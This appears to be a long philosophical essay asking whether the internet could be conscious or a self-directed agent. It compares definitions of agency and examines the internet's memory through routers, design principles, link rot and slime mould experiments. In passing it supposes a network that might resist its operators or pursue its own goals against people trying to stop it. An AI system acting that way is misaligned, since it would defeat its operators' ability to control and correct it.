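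This calculation is generous. Looking at a wall that somebody painted years ago is a thin sort of communication, and Schwitzgebel's count of other people's influence even includes that of one's own past self. But he also requires that the information guide coordinated action towards goals, and perhaps self-monitoring, so he accepts that a huge computer download would not be conscious at any speed. He thinks the United States meets these conditions. Its army goes around a mountain instead of crashing into it, and the country responded to the attacks of September 2001, watches for asteroids, counts its population and announces its positions to other countries. Schwitzgebel thinks it does all this with at least the intelligence of a small mammal.

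Some critics deny that a mind can be made of other minds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated in 1965 that nothing that feels pain can have parts that feel pain separately, and the exclusion postulate has a similar effect. Another philosopher, Ned Block, gave a good counterexample to Putnam's rule. If tiny conscious creatures moved into your brain and each took over the job of one neuron, you would behave exactly as before and still say that you were conscious, yet Putnam's rule implies that you would be unconscious.

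The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness needs fast, high-capacity synchrony between nerve cells, which would confine it to the head. Schwitzgebel replies that we would not deny experience to an intelligent alien merely because its signals took hours. Valencia and Froese (2020), in *What binds us?*, review studies in which brain rhythms synchronised between people during meaningful social interaction. But two clocks can keep the same time while exchanging very little information, so this finding doesn't show that two people have the kind of connections Clark had in mind.

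A more damaging objection, which David Chalmers suggested but did not endorse, is that the country's abilities may come mostly from its people's abilities and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel answers that much of a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may likewise belong to its visual system, which then passes the result to the rest of the brain. This is true, but a rabbit's visual system can't direct the rabbit's behavior by itself. A single citizen can plan, speak and monitor herself without the country's help, and these abilities are supposed to be evidence of a national mind.

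Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposed a principle that would let a materialist avoid the conclusion. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016) that the principle might not exclude every existing group, makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its members, and seems designed for this one purpose. Critics can also reject an earlier premise by holding that consciousness requires language or neurons. Requiring language implies that babies feel nothing, and the United States might meet the requirement anyway, since it issues statements. Requiring neurons excludes the talking aliens, so defenders of this view need to say what neurons have that other materials could not.

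Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has shown that the United States is conscious, challenged materialists to find a better criterion for consciousness, or given a reason to distrust general theories of mind.

### From a country to the internet

The internet with its users has some of what the argument needs. It has more people than the United States and carries an enormous amount of information between them, and the gaps between its parts don't count against it. But it falls short on coordinated action. The United States has an army, a legislature and a foreign ministry that act in its name, while nobody declares war, signs treaties or apologises for the internet. Its users pursue their own goals, many of which conflict. Schwitzgebel says in passing that the United States differs in the richness of its behaviour from the United States, Germany and South Africa taken together, and maybe also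 from humanity as a whole. The internet with its users is much more like humanity than like a country.

If the internet is only its machinery, without its users, it faces a different objection, which the philosopher Fred Dretske raised against the idea that a country could be conscious. He argued that a country's representations depend on the minds of other conscious beings, as a column of mercury indicates temperature only because people use it as a thermometer. Schwitzgebel accepts that nothing could be conscious if outsiders supplied all its meanings, but replies that citizens are parts of the country, not outsiders. That reply doesn't work for an internet that excludes its users. A photograph in transit is a picture of someone's grandmother only to the people at either end. Routing tables are a partial exception because routers themselves use them to direct traffic, but a map of addresses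 is a very small part of a mind.

Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, is more favourable to a collective mind. He proposes that consciousness arises when many separate observers exchange imperfect predictions and come to share a model of the world and of themselves. On this view, a person's sense of self is a summary that billions of cells have reached by communicating, and society is a "meta-organism" at the next level up. Fitz plans to test the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid whose squares change by simple rules. Learning programs will each observe part of the grid, predict what it does next and send each other messages. He will then look for a model of the whole group that no single program was given.

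This is still a research proposal. If such a self-model appeared, it would be good evidence that groups can come to represent themselves without a central controller, which would matter for agency. It would be evidence of experience only to someone who already accepted that experience consists of a shared self-model. The internet would also need such a model in addition to the messages it carries. People have many rival pictures of the internet, and no process merges them into one that the network uses to regulate itself.

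### Why the question remains open

The internet does badly under each of these theories, but that is weaker evidence than it may seem, because scientists developed the theories mainly by studying humans and other animals. Schwitzgebel argues that nobody yet knows which features of our own experience every conscious being must share. His ten candidates include unity (simultaneous experiences belong together in one larger experience) and access (an experience must be available for reasoning, memory or report). A loose collection of services has little chance of being conscious if unity is essential, but if unity is only a feature of animal minds, one of the main reasons for doubting that the internet is conscious disappears. Schwitzgebel doesn't think introspection or conceptual analysis can settle the question.

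The experts he cites disagree widely about AI consciousness. In 2023 Chalmers put the chance of AI becoming conscious within a decade at about 25 per cent, while Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2025 that it already was. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and others think conscious AI is a long way off, if it is possible at all. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25 per cent expected it within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. These opinions concern AI systems, many of which process information in a far more unified way than the internet does. The present internet is probably not conscious, but no theory is well enough established to make that certain.

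### Consciousness and agency can come apart

A firmer answer about whether a network is conscious would still leave open whether it could act on goals of its own. Graziano points out that a computer can take in information, combine it and select one of many actions, and that people make most of their decisions, possibly tens of thousands a day, without any experience of deciding. Agency requires more than selecting an action, but the other requirements don't obviously involve feeling either, and bacteria seem to meet them without it.

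Experience without agency is also possible, at least in principle. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures rooted to the ground that have sensations, thoughts and hopes about the weather but cannot do anything. They may never have existed, but the description contains no contradiction. Meditators are poor evidence for experience without agency, because they decide to sit down and to get up. Still, Fitz describes long meditation sessions in which his attention wandered and returned without his choosing either, and he concluded that the self is more a narrator than a commander.

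Consciousness and self-direction probably developed together in animals. If Graziano is right, brains evolved awareness because it helped them control attention and so act well. But in his own experiments attention continued without awareness, though less steadily, so even in animals awareness improves control but is not required for it. The internet could therefore work to protect its power supply without experiencing anything, provided that some part of it tracked the supply and could direct the rest of the network accordingly.

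## What makes a system an agent, and the argument that the internet is not one

To tell whether a network is working to protect its power supply or merely happens to keep running, we need an account of what an agent is, and biologists have not agreed on one. The Templeton Foundation (2023) illustrates the problem with a film that the biologist David Rogers made through a microscope in the late 1950s. In it, an immune cell chases a bacterium as it zigzags among red blood cells, then catches and engulfs it. The chase looks as purposeful as a cat's, although the cell has no brain.

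Philosophers have usually explained action through intentions. On this view, a person acts when her own mental states, such as thirst and a belief that the tap works, cause what she does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that beings that can't form intentions seem to be agents too, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that simple forms of agency are difficult to explain if one starts from the human kind. The internet has no obvious mental states, so the traditional account would exclude it at once, and we would learn little from applying it. Four other accounts of agency don't start from intentions.

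### Agency as a way of predicting

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, begins with three ways people predict behaviour. They can use physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. They can rely on a thing's design, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside it. Or they can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if this method makes its behaviour "reliably and voluminously predictable".

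The method works on people, fish and clams, which stay shut until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed. Dennett also extends it to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best. The philosopher Stephen Stich concludes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object qualifies if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett can partly answer this by pointing to the word "voluminously", because the assumption yields a great many predictions about a person and very few about lightning.

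Critics also worry that this makes agency depend on the observer. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would predict us perfectly without mentioning what we want. Dennett replies in *The intentional stance* that they would miss objective patterns in human behaviour that only the intentional stance can describe. This seems right, and it suggests a test for the internet. Someone who assumed that the internet wants to deliver packets quickly would correctly predict that traffic flows around a broken cable, but would be wrong whenever an operator's contracts send packets by a longer route. An engineer who knows the routing rules would get both cases right. For rerouting, at least, the supposed goal adds nothing to the engineer's description.

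### Agency as self-maintenance

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, object to definitions that depend on an observer. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer in this way, that observer would have to be an agent too, whose own boundary would need another observer, and so on forever. They therefore require an agent to meet three conditions:

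- It is an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. Gas in a container fails, because the container sets its limits.
- It is a source of its own activity. A kitten whose mother warms it fails, although the warmth is good for it, because the mother does the work.
- It acts by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease fail this condition, even though they come from that person's body.

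The condition about activity is harder to define than it looks. A diver and a person who slips off the same cliff fall in nearly the same way, and gravity does most of the work in both cases. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference in three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since system and environment each change the other. The third is one-sided because, during some interval T, the system's state changes p, one or more of those conditions. For example, the diver's legs end her contact with the rock, and she then lets gravity carry her. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what as part of the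 state, so some dependence on the observer remains.

They then describe a network of processes that would meet all three conditions. Each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network also adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of these processes going. A living cell fits this description. Something that isn't alive might fit it too, and they suggest that habits or large-scale patterns of brain activity could sustain themselves in a similar way. They exclude any system whose only norms come from outside. They also exclude regulation by a separate controller with a fixed norm, because the system as a whole must do the regulating. They leave for later the question of whether a group can be an agent.

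*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, by the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), sets a stricter condition, arguing that an agent must manufacture itself. A cell's enzymes, for example, together produce the cell's enzymes. The cell's most basic goal, to go on existing, comes from this organisation and was not assigned by anyone. A program's goals always come from a person, even if indirectly through training data. Jaeger adds that computers keep software separate from hardware, while a cell's genes encode the machinery that reads them. On this view no present machine is an agent, and Jaeger expects that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

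One can object that natural selection gave bacteria the goal of finding sugar much as programmers gave chess programs the goal of checkmate. Jaeger fairly replies that a bacterium's existence is at stake when it looks for food, while a chess program's is not when it plays. That is a good reason to say that the bacterium owns its goal, but owning a goal makes much less difference to what a system does. A chess program plays no worse because its goal came from programmers. The fact that a network didn't make its own parts is therefore little reassurance to someone who fears it might start to resist its operators.

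### Agency as adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. The definition doesn't depend on what the system is made of or who gave it its goals. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does qualify, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

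Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can choose to go left or right. Because of ice, it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that somebody usually puts the cheese on the left instead, so that it is on the right only one time in ten. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has discovered this over repeated trials will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips.

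Kenton and colleagues turn this into an experimental procedure for finding agents. The experimenter changes the rules governing some parts of the situation and watches which other rules change in response. If the mouse's rule for choosing changes when the rules for the ice or the cheese's placement change, its choice counts as a decision. The experimenter can also cut the link between where the mouse ends up and whether it gets cheese. The mouse will then stop adapting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

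The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes and how finely they divide the system. One example is a learning program with one component that chooses actions and another that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The procedure identifies two agents with different goals in a detailed model of this program, but only one agent in a coarser model. It can also wrongly identify a person and a robot as a single agent if they share a goal. Anyone who applied it to millions of computers would face these problems on a much larger scale.

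### A thermostat, a bacterium and a market

Even some simple systems count as agents under one definition but not another. The classifications of the market below, and a few of the others, are inferences from the definitions.

| Definition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes, barely | Yes | Doubtful |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Kenton and colleagues | Only together with its designers | Probably only together with its evolution | Depends on the model |
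| Jaeger | No | Yes | No |

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. But the thermostat can form only this belief and act on it in only one way, so the intentional stance helps us predict little that we couldn't predict from its wiring diagram. Kenton and colleagues imagine somebody replacing the heater with a device that cools. The thermostat would still switch the device on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the system that adapts is the thermostat together with its designers. The thermostat should also fail Barandiaran and colleagues' test for agency, because somebody else chose the temperature and the thermostat does nothing to maintain itself.

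Barandiaran and colleagues treat a bacterium swimming towards food as the model agent, and Jaeger agrees. Bacteria fit the causal definition less clearly. *E. coli* will swim towards certain chemicals that it can't digest, so its rule for swimming doesn't always change when swimming stops bringing food. Natural selection could change the rule over many generations, just as the thermostat's designers could change how it responds. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by choosing a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, so it has some way of detecting whether it is being fed.

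Markets are harder to judge, and they matter more here because they resemble the internet. When frost destroys a wheat crop, the price rises, bakers buy less and farmers elsewhere plant more. Many separate decisions add up to a sensible response that nobody directed. Traders say that the market "expects" a shortage, and this is often a useful way to talk about prices. It is much less clear what the market wants, and we can predict the higher price from supply and demand without assuming that the market wants anything.

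Under the causal definition, a model of a market that includes every farm and bakery will contain many agents, each with its own goal. A coarse model with a single variable for the market price might contain only one, because the price responds when buyers' habits change. The detailed model seems the better guide because it shows which parts of the market adapt. If every farmer and baker stopped responding to prices, nothing else in the market would adapt in their place.

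The self-maintenance view gives a clearer reason for doubt. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes agents as systems in which goals take the place of equilibria. A wheat price that settles where supply meets demand is an equilibrium, like a ball coming to rest at the bottom of a bowl. If the market collapses, farmers go bankrupt and people go hungry, but they fail by their own standards, not the market's. Farms and bakeries arguably depend on the market as much as it depends on them, which is roughly the mutual support that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an individual. But a market would also have to act on its surroundings to keep that arrangement going, and exchanges and governments usually do this instead.

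### The argument against an agentive internet

Critics of the idea that the internet might become conscious have mostly attacked one part of it at a time. *the amazing, conscious internet?*, a Weird Things blog post replying to New Scientist, comes closest to a general case. It points out that the internet moves data and records what it has moved and by which paths, with "no training, no learning". It adds that a brain has to respond to the world and make decisions, whereas the internet does not choose what it fetches and servers send data only on request. Koch had denied that a conscious internet would have survival instincts, Dennett had said that the internet developed for different purposes from a brain, and Goertzel had warned that a mere crowd of programs would not organise itself into a mind. On growth, Jaeger says that agency depends on organisation, not on size or scale.

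None of these critics states the whole argument, but their points fit together as follows:

1. A system can direct itself over time only if it has persistent memory, individual learning and channelled control.
2. The internet as a whole has none of these.
3. Nothing in the internet's growth tends to supply them.
4. From 1 and 2, the internet is not a self-directed agent.
5. From 1, 2 and 3, it is unlikely to become one unaided.

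In symbols, with A for self-directed agency and M, L and C for memory, learning and control, the first premise is

A → (M and L and C)

The absence of any one condition is therefore enough for step 4. Somebody who discovers that the internet does have a memory of its own will have refuted premise 2 as it stands, but the internet would still not be an agent if it lacked channelled control. The forecast works in a similar way. If all three conditions are necessary, the probability that the internet becomes an agent can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one:

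P(A) ≤ the smallest of P(M), P(L) and P(C)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives the internet a 50 per cent chance of acquiring memory by some date, 20 per cent for learning and 5 per cent for control. That reader should give it at most a 5 per cent chance of becoming an agent by that date.

The first premise makes memory, learning and control necessary for agency, but it doesn't make them sufficient. A parcel company might run a system that records every delivery, learns from delays and dispatches all the vans from one program. That system would have all three features and might still pursue only its owner's goals. Finding memory, learning and control in the internet as a whole would therefore remove this objection to its agency without proving that it is an agent.

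### What the premises rest on

Premise 1 is mainly conceptual, so its defence rests on what self-direction involves, and facts about routers can't establish it. The words "over time" matter because a man who can form no new memories can still pour himself a cup of tea, but can't carry out a month-long plan without notes or other people to remind him. Dennett's definition also supports a memory requirement, even though it doesn't specify a system's inner workings. It credits a system with the relevant truths that its experience has made available to it, which gives bad predictions for a system that keeps no trace of its experience. Channelled control is nearly part of the premise's meaning, because without it there are many courses of action, none of which belongs to the system as a whole.

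Individual learning is the doubtful requirement. Bacteria may be agents, yet their rules for acting come mostly from natural selection and hardly at all from the results of what each one has done. They can also survive for a long time, so the words "over time" don't remove the difficulty. People don't always need trial and error either, since someone who hears that a path is icy can take another route without falling first. The premise would be safer if it required only some source of adaptation, and required individual learning only for systems that must cope with situations neither their designers nor their ancestors met. An internet that pursued its own goals while many people tried to stop it would face such situations.

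Premise 2 is an empirical claim about the whole network. Weird Things supports it by describing what the network's parts do, which is relevant evidence but can't settle the matter. A person can remember a face even though no single neuron does. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer that the whole internet remembers or learns because many of its parts have memories and some of them learn. In *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks*, Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016) define agency for practical purposes as the capacity to perform activities in line with a set of goals. They accept that machines have no intentions of their own but attribute varying degrees of agency to them, with very little for a simple sensor and more for a program that poses as a person on Twitter and spreads propaganda. By that standard the internet contains many agents, but this doesn't make the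 internet itself an agent, just as a city doesn't necessarily have a plan because its residents do.

The causal definition suggests a way to test whether the internet as a whole is an agent. If network conditions changed so that sending more slowly, the usual response to lost packets, made congestion worse, the computers would keep slowing down until engineers rewrote their software. If the engineers count as part of the system, it adapts, but to serve the engineers' goals. The machinery alone looks much like the thermostat.

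Premise 3 is also empirical, and it is the least secure because it is about the future. The fact that the internet lacks these things now does not show that it cannot have them. It had no web in 1989, for example, and later gained one. Premise 3 does give a reason to think that ordinary growth will not produce them. Doubling the number of routers running the same rules will double the number of local decisions, but it will not make any router serve a goal of the whole. If growth means only more of the same machinery, the premise is very plausible.

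But the internet has never grown only in that sense, because its owners also replace the software. Even Weird Things said that a "genetic algorithm", a program that improves its solutions by selecting among variations, might one day optimise how data travels. The conclusion therefore depends on what "unaided" means. If it means that nobody adds memory, learning or control to the network, the argument is strong, but it describes a future that nobody expects. If it means only that nobody sets out to build an agent, the conclusion is far more interesting, but premise 3 is much weaker, because companies have commercial reasons to add memory, learning and control, and the AI agents they now connect to the network may add some of these too.

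## Memory: storing information and using it to act

To have memory, a system must store information and also use it to act. The internet's servers hold billions of photographs, messages and web pages, some of them decades old, which is why persistent memory seems the most obviously met of the three conditions for agency.

### A record and a use for it

A shop has an automatic door with a camera above it. The door opens when someone steps on the mat, and the camera records every visitor. After ten years of recordings, the door still works exactly as it did on the first day. Then the owner connects the recordings to the door, so that it stays shut for anyone filmed stealing. The same recordings are now a memory, because a theft last year affects what the door does today.

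A simple model makes the difference exact. At each time t, a system receives an observation o, updates its internal state s and chooses an action a:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ = g(sₜ)

Here f is the rule for updating the state and g is the rule for choosing the action. The past can affect the action only through the earlier state, sₜ₋₁. At first the shop's state includes ten years of video, but g depends only on whether someone is on the mat now. The video is therefore an archive, meaning a part of the state that g does not use.

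This gives a test for memory. A system has memory if two different pasts that end with the same present observation can lead it to different next actions. If they never do, the system has no memory, however much it stores. For the internet, the action has to be something the whole network does, and the observation has to include whatever people type into it. Otherwise, when an engineer remembers yesterday's outage and changes a route by hand, the engineer's memory would be counted as the network's.

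A system can pass this test without having a memory in any useful sense. If rain has rusted the shop's hinges, the door opens more slowly than it would have after a dry year, but we wouldn't say the door remembers the rain. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network*, a paper on slime moulds, defines learning as a change in a system's internal state that leads to an "appropriate" change in its response to the same stimulus. Similarly, a record should count as memory only if it helps the system choose. It must also last as long as the activity it guides, so a record that disappears after an hour can't guide a plan that takes a month.

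### What remains of one packet

Suppose someone uploads a photograph to a sharing site. Her computer keeps a copy of each packet until the server confirms that it has arrived. Her home router records which device sent the packet so that it can direct replies to it. Routers further along hold the packet briefly in a buffer, which later packets overwrite. The server writes the complete photograph to a disk and adds a line to its log. The table shows what remains afterwards and for roughly how long, though the times vary between operators.

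| Place | What remains | For how long | Who or what uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending computer | A copy of the packet | Usually under a second | The sending program, to replace lost packets |
| Home router | A note of which device is talking to which address | Minutes to hours | The router, to return replies |
| Routers along the way | The packet, then only a higher packet count | Milliseconds for the packet, until a reset for the count | Engineers who read the counts |
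| Provider's traffic records | Addresses, sizes and times for a sample of packets | Often weeks or months | Staff and programs that plan capacity or look for attacks |
| Cache near the viewers | A copy of the photograph | Minutes to days | The caching program, to answer later requests |
| Server | The photograph and a line in the log | Weeks or months for the log, until someone deletes it for the photograph | The site's staff and programs, and people who view the photograph |

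Routers normally handle a packet the same way whether or not an identical one passed through the day before. The tally of past traffic that Weird Things mentioned is usually kept only as a record. An engineer may look at last month's traffic and order a faster link, but then the record affects the network only through a person.

Caches do better on the test because an earlier request can improve how they respond to the same request later. When someone first requests a photograph, a nearby cache stores a copy, and the next person in the area who requests it gets it faster. This is a memory, but it belongs to one cache and ends when the copy expires.

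Routing tables are the best candidate for memory in the core of the network. A router builds its table from earlier announcements, so it may send identical packets down different links before and after a distant cable breaks. But most of the table describes the routes available now, and the router deletes a route when a neighbour withdraws it. Some routers also keep a score of how often each route has recently disappeared and come back. If the score gets too high, the router ignores the route for a while even though it is working. The router can therefore treat two equally good routes differently only because their histories differ, but the score usually fades within about an hour.

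Past events can occasionally have a more lasting effect on many networks at once. Suppose a company has a main link and a backup link through different providers. When the main link fails, traffic moves to the backup. With some combinations of routing rules, it stays there after engineers repair the main link, even though every link and rule is the same as before the failure. The network's present behaviour then depends on its history, so it passes the bare test. But this is closer to the rusty hinge than to a memory, because the leftover routes don't help the network do anything. Engineers have to notice the problem and reset the connection.

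### Why routers keep so few records

The internet's designers had good reasons to keep records of exchanges between computers out of the network's core. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists their goals in order of importance. After the overall aim of joining existing networks, the first was that communication should continue when networks or routers failed. Two computers exchanging data need some record of the exchange, such as how many packets one has sent and how many the other has confirmed. Some other network designs kept this record in the switches along the path. To survive the failure of a switch, such a network needs copies of the record elsewhere, and keeping copies consistent across many machines is difficult.

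The internet's designers instead left the record with the communicating computers. Clark called this "fate-sharing", because the record disappears only if the computer that needs it fails too. Any number of routers between the two computers can fail, and the exchange can resume once there is another path. The routers must therefore hold no essential information about ongoing connections. Recording who had used which resources came last among the seven goals. The designers expected military use, and Clark explained that in wartime people care more about finding resources than about accounting for them.

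Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, had already given a more general reason. Their example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A's disk may misread the file, the software may copy it incorrectly, a processor may make an error, the network may lose or alter a packet, or either computer may crash. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the network errors, so a careful program has to check the result anyway. B reads back the file it has saved, calculates a checksum (a short number that depends on the file's contents) and sends it to A, which compares it with the original's checksum. If the two differ, A sends the file again. With this check, extra reliability inside the network can save time but isn't needed to get a correct copy.

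They illustrated this with a fault at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One network there checked each packet while it was travelling between gateways (an older word for routers), but not while it was inside one. A faulty gateway began to swap two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers trusted the network's checks and repeatedly sent the source files of an operating system through this gateway, and some of the files arrived damaged. The owners had to find the errors by comparing the files by hand with their own old listings, and the network had no comparable record.

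Saltzer and his co-authors didn't conclude that the network should make no effort at all. If it lost one packet in every hundred, a file of 100 packets would arrive complete with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and a file of 1,000 packets with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

A program that had to resend the whole file after any loss would almost never finish sending a long one, so it makes sense to retry smaller pieces along the route. Saltzer and colleagues write that the end-to-end argument is "not an absolute rule".

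The two papers explain why the core of the network holds so few records, but they don't show that it couldn't hold more. Home routers and many firewalls now keep tables of open connections. If one of these devices restarts and loses its table, those connections can break even though the computers at both ends are working. Network owners accept this risk because the devices let many computers share a limited supply of addresses and block unwanted traffic. The end-to-end argument still gives engineers a reason to put most new kinds of memory at the edge, where each program can keep the records it needs. A network built this way will more easily acquire many separate memories than a single shared one.

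### How much of the web disappears

People who say the internet has a memory usually mean the web, and much of the web disappears. *When Online Content Disappears* (Pew Research Center, 2024) examined a random sample of just under a million pages collected between 2013 and 2023 by Common Crawl, a web archive. By October 2023, 25 per cent of the pages were gone: 16 per cent had vanished from sites that still worked, and 9 per cent had been on sites that no longer existed. The loss was 38 per cent for pages from 2013, and about one in five even for pages from 2021.

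Posts on social media can disappear faster. The same researchers followed almost five million posts on Twitter, now X, in the spring of 2023. By the middle of June, 18 per cent were no longer public, and half of those had disappeared within six days. Some still existed, but their owners had made their accounts private. Six per cent of all the posts disappeared and later came back.

The figures for web pages probably understate how much content has been lost. Pew Research Center counted a page as lost only if it returned one of nine error codes that clearly meant it was gone, and did not look for pages whose text had changed. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites an earlier study of web references in academic theses, which found 23 per cent of the links dead and detected changed content at a rate of about 50 per cent.

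Archives recover some of what is missing. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, runs the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked Pew's links against these copies. Across all 5.4 million links, which also included links from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia, the share that nobody could reach fell from about a quarter to a tenth once archived copies were included. A further 18 per cent still worked but had no archived copy. The Internet Archive has an interest in showing that its work matters, but it discloses that the recovery rate for the latest three years looks almost perfect partly because the Wayback Machine had taken in recent data from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample.

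These percentages are weak evidence of whether the internet has a memory. People have memories even though they forget most of what they see. An archive that lost nothing would still not count as a memory if nothing used its records. The UK Web Archive has been recording British websites since 2004. Its lead curator, Bingham (2026), reports in *The UK Web Archive* that the archive's own site was still offline in January 2026, so readers could not use it to consult two decades of records.

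In *The Internet and the Brain*, the science writer Chris Woodford imagined that the most authoritative website about dogs disappeared overnight. He compared the result to a "highly selective amnesia", from which the web would recover when somebody rebuilt the information elsewhere. The comparison fits dog owners reasonably well, since they would look for an answer and not find it. But routers would forward packets as before, and the recovery would depend on a person wanting the site enough to replace it.

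People also make many of the decisions about what to keep. In early 2025 the US government removed many pages on health, education and science, and the entire web presence of its international development agency disappeared. Libraries had prepared for such losses. The Internet Archive and its partners have copied government websites at every change of president since 2004.

Programs such as InternetArchiveBot look for dead links on Wikipedia and similar sites and redirect them to stored copies. The Internet Archive says the project that uses these programs has repaired more than 30 million links. The programs use a record of the web's past to change the present web, without a person making each decision. This is a good example of machine memory on the internet, though it serves one small task that people chose.

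### Trails, notebooks and the boundary of a system

An agent need not keep its memory inside itself. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail on its way back to the nest. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it for as long as the food lasts, and the scent fades when they stop. The colony can therefore keep returning to a place that most of its ants had never seen. *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012) describes such trails as the colony's collective memory, located in its surroundings.

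Their own experiments used *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould made of one large cell, with no brain. It leaves a layer of slime wherever it goes. The researchers first gave it a choice between two arms of a Y-shaped maze, with the same food at the end of each. When slime covered one arm, 39 of 40 slime moulds took the clean one. When slime covered both, they showed no preference, but they still went to the food.

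The researchers then placed a U-shaped barrier between each slime mould and a source of sugar. The sugar spread through the jelly underneath the barrier, so a slime mould that kept moving towards it would end up in a dead end. To get out, it first had to move away from the sugar. On clean jelly, 23 of 24 slime moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours. On jelly already covered with slime, where their own trails did not stand out, only 8 of 24 did, and they spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already crossed. Without the barrier, they reached the sugar about equally well on both surfaces, so the slime coating had not made them slow or unable to detect the sugar. The best explanation is that they needed to read their own trails to get around the barrier.

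Reid and colleagues say that memory can be defined simply as the storage and retrieval of information about past events. A library would meet that definition, but their experiment goes further by showing that the record changes what the slime mould does.

This test is difficult to apply to a slime mould because it detects its trail by touch, so the trail is part of its present input. If we hold that input fixed, its past trail can no longer make a difference, and its body alone seems to have no memory of where it has been. The Y-maze supports this reading, since the slime moulds there avoided slime from other specimens of the same laboratory stock. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, adds that they avoid places explored by starving members of their own stock but are attracted to places explored by well-fed ones. They evidently use trails as information about a place, whether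 the trails are their own or another's.

The trail passes the test only if we count it as part of the system's state. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum in New York, he looks up the address and goes there. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto's notebook is part of his memory because it plays the role for him that Inga's brain plays for her. Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, although they were less sure that this was necessary for the notebook to count as memory.

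Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that depending on something doesn't make it part of you. On their view, Otto has a poor memory and a useful notebook. The reply is reasonable, but the dispute makes little difference to agency. An agent needs a record it can reliably use, wherever that record is. Otto's notebook lets him carry out plans he could not otherwise complete, whether it is part of him or merely a tool.

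So the internet can't fail the memory condition merely because it lacks a central store or because its records are scattered. The slime mould uses a record outside its body to find its way. By contrast, the internet's servers already contain vast records, but it is hard to find anything the whole network does with them. The extended mind thesis can't remove this difficulty, because Clark and Chalmers began with Otto, who already had somewhere he wanted to go. Their argument explains how a notebook can become part of an existing agent, so it can't show that stored records alone make an agent.

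### Whose memory is Wikipedia?

Wikipedia stores nearly every past version of its articles, along with years of arguments about them. Editors consult this history to undo vandalism and avoid repeating old disputes. Programs also use parts of it, for example to restore the previous version after an obviously malicious change. The history therefore serves as a memory for the editors and programs that maintain Wikipedia. For the far larger number of people who only read the articles, Wikipedia works more like Otto's notebook, although they trust it less than he trusts his own notes.

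If Wikipedia disappeared, students would write different essays and journalists would check facts elsewhere. The network's traffic would change because people and programs would request different pages, but if those requests stayed the same, the routers would behave as before. By this measure, Wikipedia serves as memory for its users and for particular programs, not for the network itself. Even those who want the web to have a memory tend to describe people as the ones who would do the remembering. Alexander Rose, of the company behind WordPress.com, told the Internet Archive that the web as a whole needs a memory because otherwise "we" would be doomed to repeat errors or make uninformed choices.

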